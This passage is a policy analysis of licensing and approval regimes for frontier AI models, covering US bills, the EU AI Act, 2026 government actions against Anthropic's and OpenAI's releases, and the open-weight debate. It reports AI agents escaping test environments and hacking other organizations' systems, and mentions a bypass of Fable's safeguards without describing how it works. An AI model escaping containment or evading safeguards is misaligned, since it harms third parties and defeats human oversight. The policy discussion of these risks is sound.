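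Lawmakers also have to decide whether a license should include a "safe harbor", which would protect a developer that followed the rules from lawsuits over harm its model caused. Khan argues that the rest of OpenAI's June 2026 plan would mean little unless people could sue developers over severe harms, with no general exemption, but the plan states this only as a principle. The argument also applies to licensing, because a company that is protected from lawsuits once it gets approval has less reason to look for dangers the evaluator missed.

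### Proposals since 2023

Licensing was close to the mainstream in 2023. OpenAI openly advocated licenses for powerful frontier models that year, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. OpenAI's 2026 plan would not let an evaluator block a release.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known academic version of the idea. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an AI law in September 2023 and introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in 2025. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out a scheme based on the approval of drugs and aircraft. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) proposes much stricter controls, aiming to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield,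 Martin and Barten, 2025) outlines a "conditional" treaty.

| Proposal | What needs approval | Who decides | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation* | Wide deployment, and possibly development | A national regulator | Compliance with safety standards |
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework | Developing advanced general-purpose models, and some high-risk uses | An independent oversight body | Programs for managing risk, testing before release and reporting incidents |
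| *Certified Safe* | Large-scale training, then deployment | A national regulator | Experiments demonstrating safety |
| *A Narrow Path* | Training above set compute levels, large data centers and major new applications | National regulators under international rules | A case that the system is safe |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Nothing, but deployment depends on taking part in tests | The Energy Department runs the tests | Cooperation, including information on request |
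| Conditional treaty | Nothing in advance, but institutes can halt development | A network of government AI safety institutes | Acceptable audits of the model, security and management |

Anderljung and colleagues put standards, registration and reporting first, and would reserve licenses for the riskiest activities, where lighter measures seem inadequate. They argue for licensing in those cases because fines punish a company only after it has broken the rules, which is too late if the harm is large and irreversible. They also recognize that a deployment license may come too late, since a thief can take a model before its developer releases it.

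The 2023 Hawley–Blumenthal framework would have licensed developers based on their procedures. This is easier to administer than judging each model, but a company with excellent procedures can still produce a dangerous model. The senators' 2025 bill makes testing mandatory without creating a license. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and fines a developer at least $1 million a day for deploying one without taking part in the Energy Department's testing program. A developer that took part could still release a model that did badly in the tests.

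Salvador's scheme requires approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, with monitoring afterward. The US drug system is similar. A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an application, and the trial may begin after 30 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. To sell the drug, the company needs the agency's explicit approval and must supply the evidence. It would also suit AI to let training proceed unless the regulator objects but require explicit approval for deployment, because the regulator has little evidence for refusing before training and can examine the model afterward.

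The comparison with drugs is weaker when it comes to test evidence. A drug trial measures how often a fixed chemical helps or harms patients, and the chemical does not behave differently when tested, as a model might. Salvador's five main difficulties include specifying when a model is ready for deployment and running reliable experiments on it. The other three are companies that deploy without permission, the need to filter out safe models early, and the cost of the process.

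*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would make approval part of a system of prohibitions, under which some things, including superintelligence and systems that can break out of their environment, would be illegal whatever a developer could prove. It would also license the operators of large data centers, so a regulator could act against the owner of the chips as well as the developer. The plan follows the nuclear model more closely than the other national schemes do, but it depends on broad international agreement, because a country that stopped its own companies for 20 years would gain little if others carried on.

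The conditional treaty is milder: it would let developers above a compute threshold proceed under audit, though the institutes could order a pause if they found the risk unacceptable. This puts much of the burden on the institutes, because developers could continue until the institutes made that finding.

The latest academic proposal focuses on how developers build a model. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published on the legal site Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Limits on process have an advantage over a safety standard because an auditor can more easily establish whether a developer kept a model off the internet than whether the model would misbehave there.

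### The export rule of January 2025

Only one US rule has tied a license to training compute, and it never took effect. The Biden administration's Commerce Department issued the rule, called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, in January 2025. Most of it concerned chips, but it also required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in allied countries.

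Northmere could have trained its model, used it and sold access around the world without applying for anything. It would have needed a license to copy the weights to a data center abroad, unless an exception applied. But it could have published the weights on the internet without one, because the rule exempted open-weight models. This exemption fits export law, which generally does not control information that anyone can already get, and no open-weight model was then known to be above the threshold. The rule also did not cover closed models weaker than the best open ones.

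In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. It said the rule would have held back American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The diplomatic complaint was mainly about limits on chips, but the license for weights was dropped along with them, so nobody learned how officials would have judged an application or how companies would have counted their compute.

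### The three bills of 2026

In late 2026 members of Congress proposed three bills that go further. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models.

Targeted News Service reported that Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of the revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow. On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed. Targeted News Service also reported that Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3.

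| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | A plan to release an advanced model | A plan to deploy a model internally or externally | Continuing checks by outside verifiers |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
| Standard | Government approval | Safety standards set by the government | No binding federal safety standards |
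| How the government stops a model | By withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary blocks it | By an order against the model |
| Internal use | Outside the release license | Tested before it begins | Within reach of emergency orders in the July version |

MONITOR is the only one of the three with a full license. Hashim and colleagues say it formalizes the Trump administration's current practice. But approval applies to release, so companies could keep using unapproved models internally, including the ones that worried Axios's sources.

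Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, although MONITOR is the one that requires a license. SAFE would have officials test models before internal use, and the government could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or require human oversight of its research. It would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company whose model passed every test could still have to pay for the damage if that model broke into someone else's network.

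The sponsors describe the power to stop a model more narrowly. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling it "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills, said companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their models are widely used. Under Jacobs's phrase the government would have to prove a danger, while under Maloy's the company would have to prove that it had been careful. The final text will have to specify which standard applies when the tests are inconclusive.

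Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, it will drop about fivefold in that time.

FRONTIER has the most detailed published procedure for stopping a model, though the details come from the July version. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use if a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

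For Northmere, the steps would be as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination. Northmere normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close.
2. A provisional order can then stop the model for up to 45 days.
3. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
4. Northmere can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.

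The two orders together would last at most 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. A developer that ignored an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, or $900 million over a 90-day order, and a willful violation would be a crime. The orders would cover internal use, which a release license does not. But they would apply only when officials could show an imminent risk, so a model with inconclusive test results would stay in use.

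The Secretary also has to learn of the danger. The July version required outside verifiers to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, but only developers in the top tier of revenue and spending had to retain a verifier. Northmere is in the lowest tier, so officials would have to learn of the danger from its own incident reports, from employees or by chance.

Another clause in the July version would have made these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised demands by other agencies, but it would also remove options if the procedure proved too slow. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) raises a similar concern about a draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers and that Politico published in October. It argues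 that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might leave the government with less legal power to prevent a dangerous release than it has now. In June, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

The revised FRONTIER Act drops the July version's limits on state law. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws, so a federal approval would not exempt Northmere from obligations in California or New York. The change may have lost the bill some Republican support. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*) names Republican Jay Obernolte as the member introducing it, but he has not formally joined the revised bill.

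Senate leaders have been negotiating a fourth approach. Stan, relaying a Reuters report, wrote in September that their draft would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Companies could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model. The draft would cover models with the most advanced capabilities and override state laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

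Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The three bills are therefore better read as opening positions for the next Congress than as laws about to pass.

### Europe's alternative

The European Union does not require a license. A developer whose model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission, assess the risks and protect the weights, but decides for itself when to release the model. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and discuss remedies with the company. If the evaluation raises serious concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can ask for better safeguards. It can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market, and can fine a company that does not comply.

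The maximum fine of 3 percent would be €600 million for a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer that defied an order would owe $600 million in penalties after 60 days, and the total would keep rising. A start-up like Northmere would face the alternative maximum of €15 million, more than a third of its $40 million revenue, so the fine could take a much larger share of its revenue than of a large company's. Both companies might worry more about losing access to the European market.

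The Commission may soon use these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organizations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

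The AI Act may give the companies a defense, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this puts the tests outside the Commission's authority. A recital to the Act also says that a developer's duties should not apply to a model it uses for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only runs research experiments might meet these conditions, but one that writes the code for a commercial chatbot might not. If the Commission accepts a broad reading of these exemptions, a developer could keep its most powerful model in-house and have very few obligations to the EU.

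## Discretionary approval in the United States in 2026

The United States has no licensing law either, but in the summer of 2026 its government forced one company's strongest models off the market and decided when another company could release its own. Officials acted without a statute written for the purpose and published no criteria. These events are the closest thing so far to a trial of a release license.

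### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to a select group of users. Such a model could help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal shut them down. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Mythos was part of the reason for Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. Trump had rejected an earlier draft, which gave officials 90 days to review a model, because he was concerned about innovation. The final order allows 30 days.

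The order's text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how good a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered.
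3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. The order sets no limit on the time between the two.

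Under one clause, this part of the order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause gives developers less protection than it seems to, because it doesn't restrict powers that come from other laws, and another clause preserves agencies' existing authority. A third clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. Officials could therefore restrict a model under export law without violating the order, and they did so ten days later.

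### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5, which has much stronger ones, went on general sale. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter did not specify the security concern.

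The government and Anthropic agree that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards, but they disagree about how much it mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's position as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor flaws. It later ran the same tests on other models and found that all of them, including the older and much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report.

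Anthropic restored access to its models by negotiating with the government. On June 26, the government let it restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic was still working with officials to extend Mythos to its other partners.

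According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company in return trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised to give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and supply computing power for government research. These promises go well beyond fixing one bypass. A regulator with written rules could have made some of them license conditions, but it would have had to apply them to Anthropic's competitors too.

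The outcome doesn't settle whether Sacks or Anthropic was right about the bypass. It is surprising that a filter against one technique was enough if the bypass was as dangerous as Sacks said, but if it was as trivial as Anthropic said, the government shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users over a minor problem. Anthropic's tests are the only detailed public evidence, and the company had an obvious interest in the result.

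### Is using a model an export?

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a license to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the law allowed this. Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals from every country. It also cited a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology.

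The main difficulty is the definition of "export". Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". A Fable user types a request and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could argue that foreign rivals can extract a model's abilities by distillation, but the rules on foreigners in the United States exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

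Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible, particularly for weights, but points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it. Legion LegalTech, an American customer, sued on June 23 to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Fable was available again eight days later.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

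On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview the next day.

Accounts differ on what the government did with the list of partners. OpenAI said it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean no more than notification. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that officials had to clear customers first, which would amount to requiring a license for each customer. A written rule would have had to specify whether OpenAI needed only to notify the government or also to get its approval.

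On July 7, a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had approved the release (*Scoop*, 2026), and OpenAI made the model public on July 9. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with the Commerce and Treasury secretaries (Fortune, 2026). Cabinet members were therefore negotiating over the release of a single product. The delay lasted 13 days, which is short for a license, but OpenAI could not have known how long it would last when it agreed.

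Later in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). He was describing what might happen to a developer that avoided the voluntary process. His statement is the best evidence that the process was voluntary in name only, because he is the official who would use those tools.

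### The secret framework and the auditor deadline

The executive order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that it was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials planned to discuss it with companies the next day. The framework was still unpublished on October 13. Conner (2026) noted that day in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

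In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed a separate agreement with the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball describes it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a self-regulatory plan built on independent audits and internal controls. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to hire outside auditors, form internal safety teams and announce plans for technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027.

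The auditor deadline comes from the September agreement, not the executive order. It is also easy to meet. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that nothing sets a deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract on December 31 and release several models before the first audit ends.

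### What a public compute threshold would have changed

The government acted because of what these models could do, and the order's benchmark measures cyber ability, not training compute. A public compute threshold would have made the process more predictable. Northmere, which plans a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, would know before training that a threshold of 10^26 covered its model. Under the order, it has to ask officials, who apply a test it may not be allowed to see. The same threshold would also have applied to both Anthropic and OpenAI, and would have started the review before customers depended on the model.

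A compute threshold would not have resolved the dispute over Fable. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, and so the same pre-training compute, yet one was meant for the public and the other for vetted partners. They differed in their safeguards, which a compute figure doesn't measure. The bypass also came to light after release, when any review triggered by compute would already have ended.

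A threshold of 10^26 operations might have missed Mythos 5, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below it and the company did not say whether Mythos 5 was one of them. The European threshold of 10^25 would have been more likely to cover it.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests combining the two approaches. For decades, the government published the encryption key length that required an export license but kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could likewise publish a compute or capability threshold, so that developers know whether they face review, and keep the detailed cyber tests classified. Like Heim and Koessler, De Mooy would use compute only as a first screen.

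### The objection from state power

Critics from different political camps object to the way the government used its power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the process an involuntary licensing regime in which nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. The libertarian Cato Institute found it troubling for the rule of law that so few facts were public. The longest critique is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Its author, Adam Conner, also wrote the October article on the framework.

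The first complaint, about secret criteria, has changed since June. Officials discussed the framework with industry in August, so the leading companies may now know what the government wants. Customers, researchers and others outside those discussions still do not know. This secrecy favors companies that already deal with the White House over a newcomer such as Northmere.

Favoritism is harder to prove. Conner imagines an administration that gives the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the Democrats, or that holds back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. Nobody has shown that either has happened. But officials choose who gets early access without published criteria, and when they restricted Fable, they reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities.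 The request to OpenAI two weeks later counts against the idea that they only wanted to punish Anthropic. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

In February, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The ruling doesn't concern the export controls, and the government was expected to fight it, but it shows that the worry about political punishment is more than speculation. An official who can delay a release without giving reasons can punish a company without creating the kind of record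 Lin relied on, or can privately demand that a model give different answers on political subjects.

The last complaint is that a developer has nowhere to appeal. Companies can sue, as Legion did, but a lawsuit against the government is slow, and the product loses customers every day in the meantime. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. A company under such pressure may accept a demand it believes is unlawful.

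### The security case and the statutory remedy

The government has a serious argument for being able to act quickly. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If someone strips the safeguards from the public version, attackers everywhere get those abilities at once, while banks and hospitals may need weeks to repair their systems. An "is informed" letter takes effect the day it arrives, whereas a regulation takes months to write. Limited previews similarly let defenders use a model before attackers can.

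Officials also have good reasons to keep some tests secret. A published benchmark of hacking tasks would help attackers, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. But these reasons don't justify secrecy about the length of a review, the standard of proof or the right to reply.

The security case is weaker for the Fable order itself. Kessler told the committee that the government assesses risk itself, and named its testing center, CAISI, as the office responsible. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler also acknowledged that no other department had reviewed the order. The shutdown also harmed security by taking the models away from people who were using them to find and repair flaws.

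Most of the critics accept that a government may need to stop a dangerous model. Rozenshtein and Conner want Congress to write the rules, and on the day it lost access, Anthropic asked for a transparent process set by statute. De Mooy's five questions show how much such a law could specify.

| Question | Practice in 2026 | De Mooy's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Those that reach a classified level of cyber ability | Publish the kinds of ability that trigger review and the standard of evidence |
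| How long does review last? | Up to 30 days, with no rule on what follows | Allow release at the deadline unless officials invoke a legal power and give reasons |
| Who gets early access? | About 100 organizations | Publish the criteria |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | The order provides no procedure | Give written reasons and allow an appeal to another authority |
| What does the public learn? | The framework is secret | Publish yearly statistics and announce every restriction promptly |

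Under rules like these, Commerce would have had to state in writing what the bypass allowed and why that was unacceptable. Anthropic could have responded with its tests on older models, and an independent tester could have repeated them in a day or two. The government might still have won, but customers would have known its reasons.

A statute would leave some problems unsolved. Releasing models by default at the deadline protects developers from delay, but it lets a model through if the testers are short-staffed, and the Brennan Center reports that the federal cybersecurity agency has lost a third of its employees. Judges are often reluctant to overrule officials on classified evidence. A right to sue would have achieved little in 19 days without a very fast hearing, which the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have provided. Even so, published criteria and a right to be given reasons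 would make it much harder to treat two similar models differently without anyone noticing.

### Prior restraint and whether weights are speech

Even a well-written licensing law could conflict with the First Amendment. American courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules or orders that stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward. In 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified stopping them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the court struck down a state system that required films to be approved before they were shown. It held that a censor must bear the burden of proof, decide quickly and obtain a prompt ruling from a judge.

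If publishing a model's weights is speech, an agency that licenses their release resembles that film board. A law could then hardly require developers to prove that their models are safe, even though many supporters of licensing want such proof for dangers such as loss of control.

The digital-rights group EFF argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same free-speech concerns as the export controls on encryption software that it challenged in the 1990s. That challenge helped establish that "code is speech", because programmers use code to communicate ideas and methods. EFF accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules, provided they are rational and evenhanded.

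Weights fit this precedent less well than source code does. They are closer to object code, because a programmer can't learn how a model works by reading a trillion numbers the way they can by reading source code. Researchers do study and alter weights to learn how models work, so publishing them communicates something, but a law aimed at what weights do when a computer runs them is not obviously a law about ideas. The encryption cases don't settle the matter, since encryption code was also written to perform a function.

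The answer may also depend on what the license covers. Training a model on 100,000 chips looks more like industrial activity than speech, so a license to train is probably the easiest to defend. A developer has a stronger speech claim when it publishes weights. Selling access raises a different issue, because Americans have an interest in reading the text they receive, even if a machine wrote it. Legion argued in its lawsuit that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that this protection is in a different statute from the one Commerce used, although the export rules have a similar exception for widely distributed software.

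A license that depended on whether a model can break into computer networks would be much more likely to survive a court challenge than one that let officials object to the model's political answers. If the criteria were unwritten, a judge would struggle to tell which kind of test the government was applying.

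## Objections from open-weight developers

Publishing weights undermines a licensing law in practice, whether or not weights count as speech, because most license conditions assume that the developer still controls the model. Suppose a developer, Northmere, gets a license that requires it to withdraw the model if officials find a new danger, watch for customers who use it to break into networks, keep its filters working and retest every major update. Northmere can do all of this if it sells access from its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, it can do none of it for the copies other people hold.

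Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* why developers have little control over open-weight models after release. A developer can ask download sites to remove its model, but users can keep sharing copies. The developer can't see what people do with the model on their own machines, and they can train it to stop refusing requests. The download terms can forbid harmful uses, but criminals will ignore them. Companies that host open models for customers know which model each customer is running, so they could help catch misuse. Customers who fine-tune a closed model can sometimes weaken its safeguards, but its developer can cut off their access.

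The cost of losing that power depends on how late a danger comes to light. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability the tests missed. Misuse would then cost $1 billion a month, and society would need two years to build defenses. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after three months, the expected loss is

0.05 × 3 × $1 billion = $150 million

If the developer has published the weights, the misuse continues for the full 24 months and the expected loss is $1.2 billion. Publishing may still be the better choice, but its benefits have to exceed those of hosting by about $1 billion.

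### Research, security and concentrated power

Advocates of open weights say the benefits are at least that large. Thirty-two companies and industry groups, including Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face, signed a letter in July 2026 asking US policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). By August 3, more than 270 organizations had signed (EconoTimes, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, 2026). Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model themselves, organized the letter (Masnick, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed after their absence drew attention. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign, though it says it opposes a ban.

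One of their arguments is that outside research depends on access. Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers need a model's weights to study its internal workings, and a version that stays available so others can repeat their experiments. Companies regularly retire closed models, and safety filters can block legitimate work, such as simulating how people behave online, including how they insult each other. The July signatories add that defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

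This is a strong argument for giving researchers and defenders the weights, but a weaker one for releasing them to everybody. A license could require Northmere to let qualified laboratories study the model on secure machines. But somebody would have to choose the laboratories, and might leave out a small hospital's security team or a critical academic. Open weights avoid that choice, although Kapoor and colleagues note that answering some questions, such as where a model's biases come from, also requires the training data, which open-weight developers often withhold.

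Advocates also fear that licensing would leave a few companies in control of the strongest models. Those companies would decide what a model may say, and a fault in one model could affect every product built on it. With open weights, a hospital can adapt a model to its own needs without sending patients' records to the developer, and a start-up can build a product without a rival's permission. But Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models do much to reduce concentration among chipmakers and cloud companies. Training also costs so much that open models still come from only a few developers, any of which can keep its next model closed.

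Concentrated power is a serious danger, and the secret approvals of 2026 made it more concrete. A government still has ways to correct it later, such as breaking up a monopoly, forcing a company to share access or repealing a bad licensing law. None of these is easy, but a government has no comparable way to take back weights once they are released.

### Marginal risk

The most influential argument for open weights concerns how to measure their danger. Kapoor and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla's AI company, argue that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with closed models, web searches or other tools. They propose six steps for estimating it. For Northmere's weights and attacks on hospitals, the steps would be:

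1. Name the threat and the attacker, for example a criminal gang that uses the model to find flaws in hospital software.
2. Establish how often gangs already do this with existing tools.
3. List the defenses hospitals already have.
4. Estimate how much more damage the gang could do with the weights.
5. Work out how easily hospitals could respond, perhaps by running the same model on their own software first.
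6. State the assumptions and how uncertain they are.

Kapoor and colleagues found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked. In their own preliminary estimates, they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but a considerable amount in non-consensual sexual images, because users could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone. For biological weapons, they cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the necessary information.

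Those estimates date from February 2024, and the one on software flaws is now out of date. It assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers and that better models would not greatly change that balance. GPT-6 Astra, without its safeguards, can now turn known flaws into working attacks. If an open model could do the same, the fourth step would produce a very different result. Kapoor and colleagues expected analysts to repeat the method as models improved.

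The choice of baseline is a harder problem. A new open model may add little risk compared with last month's open model but a great deal compared with a web search. If regulators always compare with the latest release, they can approve many small increases in risk that add up to a large one. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5 percent together raise it by 63 percent (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year, avoids this, but it would eventually block models that are no more dangerous than those already in circulation.

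Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The second limitation matters most for open weights, because a regulator that approves a hosted model on thin evidence can reverse the decision when better evidence arrives, but it cannot undo the release of published weights.

### Regulating harmful uses instead

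Many opponents of licensing would rather regulate what people do with a model. The law firm Pillsbury says the main question raised by SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on frontier models, is whether AI law should apply to models and their developers or to applications and uses. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, said liability should rest with a user who intends harm, because a developer cannot foresee or block every use.

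This approach works well when the user is identifiable and the harm is limited. If an employer uses an open model to reject older applicants, a court can order the employer to pay compensation without restricting the model. The approach works badly against an anonymous gang in another country, or against an attack that kills thousands of people before anyone can be prosecuted. For open models that have already spread, though, it is almost the only approach left. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop the spread of image generators that run on a phone, but that authorities could still act against versions tailored to make sexual images and against the sites that distribute those images.

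### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 went further than any other American bill of its time toward holding developers responsible for what others did with their weights. It forbade a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. It did not create a license, because no official had to approve a model.

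The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, Northmere's run of 2 × 10^26 would have cost $140 million and met both tests. If computing prices have since halved, as the earlier trend implied, the same run now costs about $70 million, and the bill would cover only runs above about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the FLOP threshold but not the dollar threshold, which would have risen with inflation. The bill would therefore have covered fewer models of a given size each year, even though better training methods were making them more capable.

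The rules that worried open-weight developers changed several times. The table compares three versions, based on an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) and the final text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

| Rule | Early June 2024 | Committee's June amendments | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must be able to shut down | All copies on its own or a cluster operator's computers, except some licensed ones | Training, the model, and modified versions it controls | Training, and only those models and versions it controls |
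| When fine-tuning makes a new model with a new responsible developer | Above 25 percent of the original compute | From 3 × 10^25 FLOP | From 3 × 10^25 FLOP, if it costs over $10 million |
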